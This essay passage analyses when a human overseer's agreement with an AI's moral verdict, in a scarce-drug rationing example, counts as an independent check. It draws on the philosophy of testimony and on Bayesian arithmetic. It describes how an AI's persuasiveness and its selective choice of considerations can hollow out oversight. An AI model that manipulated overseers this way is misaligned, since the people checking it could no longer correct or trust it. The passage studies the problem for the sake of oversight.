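An overseer could move from direct to indirect justification without noticing. Suppose the official objects that people are of equal worth at any age. The AI immediately replies that its rule does treat people equally, because everyone is young first and old later. She isn't sure this answers her objection. It doesn't obviously help people who are already old and had no such rule in their favor when they were young. But the reply was so quick and clear that she assumes the AI has thought this through, and she drops the objection. She would say the argument convinced her, but she was actually relying on the AI's apparent expertise.

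Her belief might still be justified if arguing well is a good sign of judging well. But she agreed because she believed the AI was an expert, so her agreement can't be evidence that it is one.

Skill in argument is probably a worse guide to an AI's judgment than to a human expert's. In Goldman's debate, each expert faces a rival who knows the field, whereas the AI faces only the official. Language models can also produce fluent arguments for many different conclusions. If the official asked the AI to defend putting the old first and it argued just as well, she would know that its fluency didn't depend on being right.

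In defining expertise, Goldman separates a field's "primary" questions from its "secondary" questions, which are about the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent people in the field think of them. Someone can know the answers to the secondary questions extremely well and still be largely wrong about the primary ones. An AI may know the debate about rationing better than anyone at the agency, and its quick reply about equal worth is good evidence that it does. The reply is much weaker evidence that the AI has given equal worth the right weight.

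The official can try to find out what is persuading her by imagining that the same text came from a lobbyist for a company that sells the drug mostly to young patients. She probably has direct justification if she would still accept the argument after checking the figures. But if she would want to know what the lobbyist had left out, she has been relying on the AI to have considered whatever the argument doesn't mention.

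### Whether the AI could simply tell her enough

Hills's account suggests that we can test whether the official has done her own thinking simply by checking whether she understands. But philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to come from one's own thinking. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett calls those who believe that testimony can transmit understanding "optimists" and those who deny this "pessimists".

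The philosopher Paulina Sliwa is optimistic that testimony can give people moral understanding. Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, uses an example to explain Sliwa's disagreement with Hills. Emily, an ethics scholar, tells a first-year student that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. On Hills's view, the student now knows why plagiarism is wrong but doesn't understand why until he grasps the connection for himself. On Sliwa's view, he and Emily are in the same kind of mental state, but she knows more, such as how stealing can apply to ideas and how plagiarism differs from copyright infringement. If she told him enough of this, he would understand too. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, also holds that understanding why an action is wrong is the same as knowing why, and that grasping is a way of knowing, not a separate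 mental state.

Croce raises two problems for Sliwa's view. First, it is hard to say how much knowledge would be enough for understanding. Second, the student could hear every relevant reason from Emily, believe them all and still have no idea how those reasons explain why plagiarism is wrong. A patient can likewise learn from a doctor why acid reflux makes asthma worse without being able to follow the explanation.

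The second objection seems right about some listeners, but the official can't assume that Sliwa is wrong. If Sliwa is right, the official could gain moral understanding from the AI by taking a long enough series of its statements on trust. She could then pass Hills's tests, but her agreement would still give her no evidence about the AI. On Hills's view, she has to do some of the thinking herself, but she might start from premises she got from the AI. On either view, the official can't know whether her agreement is a check without asking what her understanding is based on.

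Boyd takes a position between these two in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, arguing that testimony can give moral understanding when it is "cooperative", meaning that the listener's own background beliefs contribute significantly to that understanding. If the official has spent years dealing with shortages, a single remark from the AI about years of life might be enough for her to see how it bears on the drug. This looks more like a check than pure deference does, provided her background beliefs didn't also come from the AI.

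Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* argues that relying on moral testimony is no more problematic than relying on testimony about anything else. In one case, Sam sees a child drowning, can't decide whether saving the child is worth ruining his new suit, and phones a friend, who tells him to save the child. Sliwa thinks Sam was right to ask, and that the case is odd because he didn't already know the answer. That seems a good defense of asking, but if Sam knew so little about right and wrong, he couldn't have noticed if his friend had given him bad advice.

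### Feelings that don't fit the verdict

Robert Howell's worry about moral testimony concerns character. As Hills summarizes his view, someone who learns from testimony that giving to the needy is right may know this but, unlike most people, not feel moved to give or "just see" that giving is right. Her belief is then cut off from the rest of her moral outlook, and Howell thinks virtue requires the two to fit together.

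A mismatch between an overseer's feelings and the verdict she has accepted could be useful. An official who accepts on the AI's word that the young come first, but still feels uneasy turning away a 75-year-old, has a reason to re-examine the verdict. If the AI had explained its reasons so well that her feelings changed too, she would have lost that warning, which would be good only if the AI were right.

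How much weight such unease deserves depends partly on what moral understanding is. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Sliwa defines it as the ability to know right from wrong, and she objects that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much to moral understanding. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* points out that, on Sliwa's view, even a gut feeling that something is wrong can count as moral understanding. An official who has cared for a dying parent might recognize that the agency's rule wrongs older patients without being able to explain how. The official would do badly on Hills's tests, because most of them require explanations or inferences.

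If she went only by arguments, she would have to set this feeling aside, and the AI is probably much better than she is at putting reasons into words. Gut feelings can be prejudices, but an overseer who counts only what she can defend in an argument may ignore some of what she knows.

### Seeming to understand why something false is true

Hills and Sliwa agree that moral understanding requires truth. As Croce puts it, you can understand why plagiarism is wrong only if it is wrong. (Whether understanding in general requires truth is less settled than whether knowledge does, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*.) So if the AI is wrong and the young should not come first, the official can't understand why they should, even if she seems to.

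She could still do nearly everything someone with real understanding does. She could explain the rule to a patient's family, apply it to the second drug and give the same reason each time. The abilities Hills describes require the *right* explanation and *successful* inferences, so strictly she would lack some of them. But she couldn't tell this from how easily the explanations came to her.

Linda Zagzebski was more hopeful, writing in a passage Grimm quotes that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". If so, the official could tell by reflection whether she had understood. Grimm argues that understanding is much less open to reflection because, on his account, it requires an accurate picture of what depends on what and a reliable connection between that picture and the world, and a person can be wrong about whether she has either. Someone who thinks the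 music made the cup spill can test that by turning the music up, but the official has no comparable way to test whether equal worth outweighs years of life.

Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, notes that most recent work takes moral understanding to be understanding why some moral claim is true. But people can also understand how a single consideration bears on what to do. The official may fully understand how the extra years count in favor of treating the young first, and that would be real understanding even if the verdict were wrong. Her understanding would also make the mistake harder to notice, because if she asked herself whether she understood the AI's argument, she could truthfully answer that she understood every reason in it.

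## When does a person's agreement count as independent evidence?

Suppose the official has read the AI's argument, thought it over and concluded that the young should come first. The agency's director already knows that the AI thinks so. Should the official's agreement make the director any more confident that the AI is right?

Goldman asks the same question about experts. A layperson may want to side with the majority of experts, but some of that majority may simply believe whatever another member tells them. In his extreme example, a guru has followers who accept all his opinions without question. Counting each follower as a further reason to believe the guru would be like trusting a rumor more each time you heard it, even though everyone repeating it got it from the same source.

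### What a second believer adds

Goldman's proof uses likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly evidence supports a claim. The ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying your earlier odds by this ratio gives your new odds.

Let H be the claim that the young should come first, X the fact that the AI accepts H, and Y the fact that the official accepts it. If the director knows only about the AI, the ratio is:

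P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)

If he knows that both accept H, it is:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H)

The probability that both accept H is the probability that the AI does, times the probability that the official does given that the AI does. So the ratio for both is the product of two factors:

[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

The left-hand factor is the ratio for the AI alone, so the right-hand factor is everything the official adds. If she believes whatever the AI believes, she is certain to accept H once the AI has, whether H is true or false. Her factor is then 1/1, and the director's odds don't change. Her agreement supports H only if her factor is greater than 1, which means that once the AI has accepted H, she is more likely to accept it if it is true than if it is false.

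Her factor can also be 1 even if she often disagrees with the AI. Goldman calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" of a source if they are just as likely to follow it when it is wrong as when it is right, whether that likelihood is 80 percent or 40 percent. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student, Chad, who rolls a die during a logic exam. He copies his friend Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If Beth is good at logic, Chad will usually be right, but once you know her answer, you learn from his only whether he rolled a six.

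If an official rejected 60 percent of the AI's good verdicts and 60 percent of its bad ones, perhaps because she dislikes any change to the agency's rules, her approvals and objections would not help the director tell which verdicts were good. She would still look like a demanding overseer, because she rejected most of the verdicts.

Frequent agreement doesn't by itself show that two people lack independence. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Goldman's "full conditional independence" allows for this, because it requires only that any link between two people's beliefs comes from each of them responding to the truth. A second believer adds some evidence even if this independence is only partial.

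### Two ways to be independent

Goldman describes two ways someone might avoid a mistake the first believer made. One is to bypass the first believer entirely, as a second eyewitness does, or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. The official would do this if she worked out who should get the drug before she read the AI's answer.

The other is to listen to the first believer's reasons and test them against objections the first believer never considered. If the objections fail, the listener agrees, but she would have disagreed if one had succeeded. People hope an overseer will do this with an AI's arguments. When the official reads that older people have had a fair share of life, she might think of patients who spent most of their lives ill or in poverty, and ask whether the argument still works for them.

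In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén holds that you can evaluate someone's arguments without losing epistemic autonomy, which he measures by how little other people's opinions directly influence your own. He also notes that we don't always ask experts what they believe all things considered. A doctor giving a second opinion may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what she concludes from the symptoms and test results. Likewise, the official could tell the director what she thinks of the AI's argument on its own, even if the AI's word has some influence on what she privately believes.

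But evaluating an argument makes her agreement informative only if she might have rejected it. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad copies Beth's answers and then double-checks them. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad catches half of her mistakes without spoiling any correct answers. His agreement then doubles the odds that her answer is right, from 5:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91 percent. If he would never change an answer, his agreement adds no evidence, however long he spends checking.

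Barnett also considers a case in which Beth comes up with an argument and persuades Chad with it. He says the value of Chad's agreement as evidence depends on how likely Chad was to be persuaded if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. We have to judge both likelihoods without using the fact that he was persuaded. If Beth is so charismatic that she would have persuaded him either way, his agreement adds little.

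### How better persuasion weakens the check

Suppose the AI's verdict alone makes the director 80 percent confident that the young should come first, which is odds of 4 to 1. The official accepts 90 percent of the AI's true conclusions and 30 percent of its false ones, so her agreement triples the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. She rejects 10 percent of the true conclusions and 70 percent of the false ones, so her rejection divides the odds by 7 and lowers the director's confidence to about 36 percent.

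Now suppose the AI becomes more persuasive, and the official accepts 95 percent of its true conclusions and 85 percent of its false ones. Over 1,000 verdicts, of which 800 are true, the two situations compare as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True verdicts she accepts | 720 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| False verdicts she accepts | 60 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Chance a verdict is true if she accepts it | 92% | 82% |
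| Chance a verdict is true if she rejects it | 36% | 57% |

Her agreement now adds almost nothing to the 80 percent that the director started with. She also rejects only 70 verdicts instead of 220, and each rejection is weaker evidence of an error. A verdict she rejects is now more likely to be right than wrong, when before it was probably wrong, so a director who wanted only the most likely answer would overrule her.

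The official may be as careful as before, reading every argument closely and looking for objections, but find that the AI has a plausible reply to each one. How independent she is therefore depends on the AI's skill at arguing as well as on her own care. An AI can make false conclusions more convincing by choosing which considerations to mention.

Persuasiveness isn't always harmful. If clearer explanations led her to accept 99 percent of the true conclusions and still only 30 percent of the false ones, her objections would become much more informative, because a verdict she rejected would have only a 5 percent chance of being true. Persuasiveness is harmful when the AI gets better at arguing for whatever it has concluded, true or false. People may already be far from telling true conclusions from false ones this well. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that they don't distinguish well enough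 between correct and incorrect AI advice, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people checking facts tended to over-rely on an AI's judgment when it came with evidence and reasoning.

The same acceptance rates determine how much the director can learn about the AI from the official's agreement. Suppose he thinks the agency is equally likely to have a sound AI, which is right 90 percent of the time, or a poor one, which is right half the time. At her original rates, the official would accept 84 percent of the sound AI's verdicts and 60 percent of the poor one's. If she accepted ten in a row, and her judgments were independent of one another, the director could be about 97 percent confident that the AI was sound. At her later rates, she would accept 94 percent of the sound AI's verdicts and 90 percent of the poor one's, so ten acceptances in a row would leave him only 61 percent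 confident.

### Making the same mistakes without copying

Two people can fail to be independent even if neither has influenced the other. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by how it struts, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They may all have discovered it separately. But if they all say a certain chicken is male, you should still be only 90 percent confident that it is, because you knew in advance that they would all agree.

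The official and the AI may have learned about rationing from the same books and articles. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this with an "overlap coefficient", the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. At 0.5, half of the AI's evidence is new to her. If a more capable AI draws more evidence at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap stays equal to the share of the whole pool that the person already has. So if the official had already thought of three of the six considerations about the drug, she should expect to know half of what the AI relies on, whether it relies on two of them or all six.

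People can easily mistake this kind of agreement for confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who wrongly treats her own evidence and the AI's as independent, and so counts the shared part twice. The director may be unable to correct for this by comparing the official's memo with the AI's answer. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that people generally can't tell from the reports alone when several of them come from a common source.

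How much the overlap matters depends on which mistakes the person and the AI share. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the AI was right on 90 percent and the official on 70 percent. Their errors were independent, and an answer they agreed on was right about 95 percent of the time. If they were never wrong on the same question, an answer they agreed on would always be right. Barnett suggests that something close to this can happen when people have complementary skills. An official who had worked for years with older patients might be especially good at spotting the mistakes of an AI that undervalued those patients.

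At the other extreme, the official might be wrong on every question the AI got wrong. They would then agree on 700 correct answers and 100 incorrect ones, so an answer they agreed on would be right only 87.5 percent of the time. The AI alone is right 90 percent of the time, so her agreement should make the director slightly less confident. Her factor in Goldman's formula would be less than 1, because she would be more likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong than when it was right.

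### Coady's objection

In *When experts disagree* (2006), Coady argues that Goldman relies on a "non-independence principle" that isn't true in general. According to this principle, if you know two people's opinions are completely non-independent, you should give weight to no more than one of them. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain Coady's objection with the example of a weather forecast. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record rely on her, their trust gives you more reason to believe her forecast. They may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, which makes them "meta-experts". So an official who copies the AI's verdict about the drug might still give the director a reason to believe it, if the official is good at telling which AIs to trust.

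A person's agreement can be evidence for a verdict she hasn't checked. Suppose again that the AI is equally likely to be sound or poor, and that a sound AI's verdicts are right 90 percent of the time and a poor one's 50 percent. The director has no view of his own about the drug, so the AI's verdict makes him 70 percent confident. The official never checks individual verdicts, but she decides whether to rely on an AI at all, and she would rely on 80 percent of sound AIs and 20 percent of poor ones. If she relies on this one, it is 80 percent likely to be sound, and the director's confidence in the verdict should rise to 82 percent.

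But Goldman's formula gives the same result. From the director's point of view, the official is more likely to accept the AI's verdict when it is true, because true verdicts come more often from the kind of AI she trusts. So she isn't a non-discriminating reflector. Coady also objects that Goldman simply assumes a second believer leaves the probability of H unchanged, but this follows from the definition when that believer is a non-discriminating reflector. His objection is better taken as a warning that someone who copies every answer may still have used good judgment in choosing whom to copy.

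Barnett answers a similar argument from Jennifer Lackey by distinguishing Chad's opinion of Beth from his agreement with her. If you already know that he has checked how reliable she is and decided to trust her, you have a reason to believe her answers even if he is ill and misses the exam. If he copies one of them, that gives you no more reason to believe it. In the same way, once the director knows that the official trusts the AI, he learns nothing more from seeing her approve its verdict about the drug, or its next fifty verdicts.

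The objection is also of little use to an overseer unless she can recognize a good moral adviser. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the objection persuasive for climate science, where scientists understand the relevant methods and even laypeople can look at qualifications and peer-reviewed publications. An AI has no comparable credentials for judging fairness. If the official trusts it because its earlier moral arguments convinced her, she may have been just as likely to trust an AI with poor moral judgment that argued equally well, and the director should stay at 70 percent.

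Coady himself denies that anyone could be a moral expert, because he thinks morality is too vast and shapeless for anyone to know much more about it than most people do. If he is right, the official has no moral experts to identify. Alexandra replies that history and geography are vast and shapeless too, and that a morally sensitive historian who had studied many cultures would probably know more moral truths than most of us. That seems a good reply, but someone would still need to distinguish such a historian from one who was merely well read.

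### If there are no moral facts

All of this assumes that moral verdicts can be true or false, which some readers will doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement distinguishes disagreements about belief from those about matters of taste. If putting the young first were like preferring coffee to tea, the official's agreement would show only that she and the AI had the same taste.

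Goldman raises a similar problem about science. On one reading he describes, some social constructionists think that scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with other scientists and never reflect nature. If so, nobody could have reason to think a scientist was more likely to accept a hypothesis when it was true, and agreement among scientists would never add evidence. He sets this view aside as extreme. Doubts about moral facts are much more common, so an account of moral oversight should be of some use to people who have them.

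One option is to replace "true" with "what the overseer would still accept after fuller and fairer reflection". The official would check the survival figures, hear from older and younger patients, consider the best objections to each side, and take her time. The question is then whether she is more likely to accept a verdict now if it would survive that reflection than if it wouldn't. The arithmetic stays the same, but 90 and 30 percent become her current acceptance rates for verdicts that would and wouldn't survive. You don't have to believe in moral facts to think she could get this wrong. If she approved the rule on Monday and abandoned it on Friday after talking to the patients it would turn away, she would probably say Monday's decision was a mistake.

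This standard has problems. Careful reflection might lead the official and a 75-year-old patient to different conclusions, and the agency would have to decide whose counted. The official's conclusion might also depend on whom she heard from first, in which case there would be no settled view for her present judgment to match. And if the AI supplied all the facts and objections, she might end up endorsing whatever it had argued for, and its verdicts would then count as correct simply because it had persuaded her. To use this standard as a check, she would need to hear from people whose views did not come from the AI.

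## Does it matter that the AI chose which considerations to present?

The AI presented the official with three reasons for treating the young first and left out at least three against it. Suppose she has checked everything it said and found that young patients do gain more years from the drug, that a 75-year-old has had more of life than a 20-year-old, and that a survey confirms most people would choose a young-first rule for their whole lives. How much these true statements should move her still depends on the AI's selection rule, the rule it uses to decide which facts or considerations to report.

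### Three heads out of ten flips

Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about AI and human reasoning, gives an example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* A coin is equally likely to be biased two to one toward heads or toward tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How confident should you be that the coin favors heads?

Yudkowsky answers that the probability that the coin favors heads could be almost any figure, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. A head is twice as likely with a coin that favors heads (2/3 against 1/3), so each head you know about doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker picked three flips at random and all were heads, the odds double three times, to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. If he always reports every head, you also know that the other seven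 flips were tails, so the odds double three times and halve seven times, to 1 to 16, or about 6 percent.

He might instead name three heads whenever there are at least three. Then you have learned only that the ten flips included three or more heads. This happens 99.66 percent of the time with a coin that favors heads and 70.09 percent with one that favors tails, so your confidence that it favors heads should be 0.9966 / (0.9966 + 0.7009), or about 59 percent. If he always names the first three heads, you also know that flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 were tails, which lowers your confidence to 11 percent.

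| How the speaker chose | What you learn | Chance the coin favors heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picked three flips at random | Three flips out of three were heads | 89% |
| Names any three heads, if there are that many | At least three of the ten were heads | 59% |
| Names the first three heads | Three of the first nine were heads | 11% |
| Names every head | Exactly three of the ten were heads | 6% |

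The speaker says the same true sentence in every row. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show hides money behind one of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host opens door 2, which has nothing behind it. If he always opens an empty door that you didn't pick, the money is behind door 3 two times out of three, so you should switch. If he would have opened door 2 whatever was behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to have the money. If he opens a door only when you have picked the one with the money, you should keep door 1.

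A speaker's stopping point can matter too. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Tom Breton suggested lowering your estimate on learning that a one-sided advocate is about to speak, then raising it with each point he makes. Yudkowsky replied that your estimate should start at 50 percent, rise with each point and fall sharply when the advocate stops, because you don't know until then that he has nothing more. In the coin example, suppose the advocate reports the heads one at a time until he runs out. After five heads, you should be 81 percent confident that the coin favors heads. If he then says that's all, you should drop back to 50 percent, because five heads and five tails favor neither side.

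Another commenter pointed out that if lightning struck the advocate just after he announced his conclusion, you would have almost no reason to change your mind. An AI's short answer is a little like that interrupted speech. Chatbots often give a handful of reasons whether they could have given three or thirty, so the official can't infer much from the AI stopping at three. Nor can she infer much from it finding three, since it could probably have found three for treating everyone alike. If she assumes that its reasons are a fair sample of the arguments about age and rationing, she is making the mistake economists call selection neglect, as if she assumed that the speaker who looks for heads had picked flips at random.

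### Deductions and their premises

The official can't see the unreported flips of a coin, but she can examine an argument for herself. That seems to make the selection rule irrelevant for at least one kind of argument. In a deductively valid argument, the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false. For example:

1. The agency should give the drug first to the patients who would gain the most years of life from it.
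2. Young patients would gain the most years.
3. So the agency should give the drug first to young patients.

If both premises are true, the conclusion is true, and nothing the AI left out can change that. The conclusion would still follow if the official got the argument from an ethicist or from a lobbyist for the drug's manufacturer.

But she will rarely be certain of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a theorem of Patrick Suppes for such cases: the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The idea is that the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. So if the official is 90 percent confident of each premise, she should be at least 80 percent confident of the conclusion:

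P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8

The guarantee gets weaker as an argument gets longer. If a valid argument has five premises, each 90 percent probable, its conclusion is guaranteed to be at least 50 percent probable. With ten such premises, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

Suppose the AI could also have argued that everyone who needs a scarce life-saving drug should have an equal chance of getting it, that putting the young first denies old patients an equal chance, and that the agency therefore should not put the young first. This argument is valid too, and she might well be 90 percent confident of each of its premises if she considered them alone. She would then have to be at least 80 percent confident that the agency should put the young first and at least 80 percent confident that it shouldn't, which is impossible because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100 percent.

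At least one of the four premises must be false, so her uncertainties about them have to add up to at least 100 percent, but they now add up to only 40. If she lowered her confidence in all four equally, none could stay above 75 percent, and each argument would then guarantee its conclusion a probability of only 50 percent. Or she might decide she is surer of equal chances than of maximizing years of life, and reject the first argument's main premise. Either way, she was 90 percent confident of that premise partly because she hadn't heard the second argument.

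So selection can mislead her even when the AI gives a valid argument with plausible premises, because the omission can make a premise look more secure than it is. This is much less of a worry when the AI says that 600 doses will treat 200 patients at three doses each, because nobody has an equally good argument for a different answer. Moral premises strong enough to settle who gets a scarce drug are seldom that secure.

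### When one omission reverses the verdict

The AI's actual answer about the drug was a list of pro tanto reasons, not a deduction, so reasons it didn't mention could outweigh the ones it listed.

To see how much an omission can do, suppose that after careful thought the official would give the six considerations these weights:

| For putting the young first | Weight | Against it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
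| More years of life | 5 | Equal worth at any age | 5 |
| A fair share of life already | 2 | Danger of the precedent | 3 |
| What most people would choose | 1 | Past contributions | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **Total** | **9** |

If she considered all six considerations, she would narrowly reject the AI's verdict. With only the AI's three reasons, the score is 8 to 0 in favor of the young. Even if the AI left out only the precedent, she would still favor the young by 8 to 6. She would probably be less suspicious of that answer, because it gives reasons on both sides.

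One could try to turn this weighing into a deduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the philosopher Richard Holton suggests that moral principles contain a hidden "that's it" clause. The rule against lying would then mean that if an action is a lie, and that's it, the action is wrong. "That's it" means that no other moral principle overrides this one, given the facts. The official could make the AI's argument valid in the same way by adding the premise that nothing outweighs its three reasons, but she couldn't check that premise by studying the three reasons more closely.

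My table of weights may seem to treat reasons as having fixed weights that can be added up. Jonathan Dancy thinks that is a mistake. On his view, which he calls holism, the same fact can be a reason in one situation and no reason at all in another. For example, that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it. But if the remark would also be offensive, Dancy holds that its being funny may not count in its favor at all, rather than counting and being outweighed. Other facts can strengthen a reason, as when a joke would lift an overly somber mood, or enable it to count in the first place, as when the audience will enjoy the joke.

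In the drug case, suppose the older patients would gain fewer years partly because the agency turned them away during an earlier shortage and their illness got worse. Then it is doubtful that their shorter prospects should count against them at all. The AI's statement that the young would gain more years is still true, but it is a weaker reason to favor them, or no reason at all. The official might not think to check the agency's own history, because it wouldn't normally appear on a list of reasons for and against an age rule.

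Some philosophers reply that the full reason was always more complicated, something like "the young would gain more years, and nobody wrongly shortened the prospects of the old." This makes little difference for the official, because the AI would have given her part of a reason and left out the part that mattered.

It matters more to the official whether such effects follow a pattern. Dancy's opponents argue that holism is compatible with moral principles, because a limited number of factors might strengthen, weaken or cancel reasons in regular ways. If so, she could learn those factors and check for them. Dancy once described a good moral judge as having a "contentless ability" to see what matters when it matters, which she couldn't turn into a checklist. Selim Berker objects that if nobody could ever state how reasons combine into a verdict, it becomes unclear what it means for a fact to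 count in favor of anything. That is a serious problem for the most radical version of Dancy's view, but the official's difficulty arises from a milder claim, that a fact she hasn't heard can change the importance of one she has.

### Is a hand-picked argument still evidence?

One response would be to ignore the AI's argument. Yudkowsky's essay describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. He doesn't lie, but he mentions only the signs that suggest a diamond, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds. He would have argued for this box whatever was inside, so his having a case may seem to give you no reason to believe him.

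The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, disagrees. Even a clever person can't find a convincing argument for many false claims, so finding one is some evidence that the claim is true. Suppose an AI could find an argument that survives the official's checks for 95 percent of true verdicts and 60 percent of false ones. If she was 50 percent confident in a verdict beforehand, a surviving argument should raise her confidence to 61 percent. If the AI could find such arguments for 90 percent of false verdicts, her confidence should rise only to 51 percent.

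dkl9 adds that if people can easily argue you into false beliefs, you must be finding the wrong things convincing. That seems too harsh for moral questions, where there are often good arguments on both sides. *MoReBench* (2025) is a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which experts in moral philosophy wrote scoring criteria. To test the criteria, the researchers asked two groups of experts to write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of answers got average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers had chosen dilemmas with more than one defensible answer and wanted criteria that favored neither, so the scores don't mean that both conclusions were equally right. They do suggest that the quality of someone's reasoning in such a dilemma is a poor guide to which side is right.

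The question of who should get the scarce drug first is probably of this kind. A good argument for putting the young first shows that the position is defensible, which the official could have guessed. dkl9's point is stronger for a verdict like giving the drug to the tallest patients first, because it would be hard to find an argument for that verdict that passed her checks.

Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing arguments you dislike on the grounds that they were filtered. If an opposing argument annoys you, you probably already know the subject, including the best arguments for your own side. You then have no reason to suppose that the speaker is hiding more points in your favor, and you have to deal with the arguments he made. You should be more careful when you are new to a question and have heard only one side.

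An official who has dealt with shortages for years and dislikes age limits can't dismiss the survival figures just because the AI picked them. A new official with no settled view has more reason to wonder what the AI left out. If either worried about selection only when she disliked the AI's verdict, her approval would depend mostly on what she already believed.

The official also has an advantage over the person with the coin, because she can often find missing moral considerations by thinking, while nobody can work out how the seventh flip landed that way. The Londoners in the rationing workshops, for example, thought of the equal value of older people's lives without an AI to suggest it. If the official could think of all six considerations herself, it wouldn't matter which three the AI had chosen.

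She can't learn just by thinking, though, that the drug has a dangerous side effect in some young patients, or that the agency once turned older patients away. She is also most likely to miss the considerations she has always overlooked. If she has never taken old age seriously, she may think about the AI's answer for an hour and conclude that it covered everything.

### Noticing what matters

Telling which facts of a case matter morally is itself a skill, which Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call "moral sensitivity" in *Beyond Verdicts*. They surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models and found that almost all used cases in which someone had already picked out the relevant facts. They compare this to doing "99% of the work" for the model and then testing it on the last 1%.

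The 99 percent is a figure of speech, but the comparison applies to overseers too. When the AI hands the official three neatly stated reasons, it selects the considerations for her, as those researchers did for the models. She may evaluate the reasons very well, but only after the AI has decided what the question is about. If the AI fails to notice what matters to older patients, her check comes too late to catch the omission.

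People and models can be good at reasoning from considerations but bad at finding them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) divided moral competence into five tasks: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighting them, connecting them to reasons, reaching an overall judgment, and recognizing what further information is needed. They had about 590 people compare answers from six models and members of the public. On 12 published cases, no model did worse than the public on any task, and several did better. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant detail, and had a similar number of people compare the answers. Three of the six models did worse than the public at identifying the relevant features, though all six were about as good as the public at connecting features to reasons and drawing conclusions. The test was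 small, it used the best of several human answers to each case, and the models are now old.

Newer models are less affected by distracting material. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without added noise such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. The noise often changed how many features a model listed but had little effect on their content. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, lists made with and without noise averaged 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

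The researchers acknowledge that a model could pass this test by giving the same generic list every time. An AI that always overlooked the equal worth of older patients would also pass, because it would do so with or without the noise. A stable list also doesn't guarantee a stable verdict, since a model might name the same considerations after reading a sad story but weigh them differently. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the source of the emotional stories, found that the stories shifted models' moral judgments, and that negative ones made models more disapproving of other people's behavior.

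Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. Snoswell and colleagues found that none of the 69 papers had investigated whether models' verdicts were actually based on the justifications they gave. So even if the AI had listed all six considerations, the official couldn't assume that it had weighed all six in reaching its verdict.

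An AI can also recognize a consideration and still leave it out of an answer. *MoReBench* scored models' reasoning partly on whether it identified the relevant considerations, and the 14 models it tested in 2025 met about half of those criteria. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, overlooked the patients in a dilemma about using AI to help with mental health. But Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underestimates how well models can identify considerations. When they asked three leading models to write scoring criteria, as philosophers had done for the benchmark, the models' lists covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' lists. The same models' ordinary answers scored only 68 to 72 percent.

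Much smaller models also covered 81 to 86 percent when they wrote lists, and two of them beat one of the leading models, so the listing task may be easy or its automated judge lenient. Still, the gap between lists and answers suggests that models leave out considerations they could have named. Zhu and Lazar say that what a model includes in an ordinary answer depends substantially on how its developers fine-tuned it. So if the AI doesn't mention equal worth, the official can't conclude that it couldn't have named it, because its training may have made it more likely to mention years of life.

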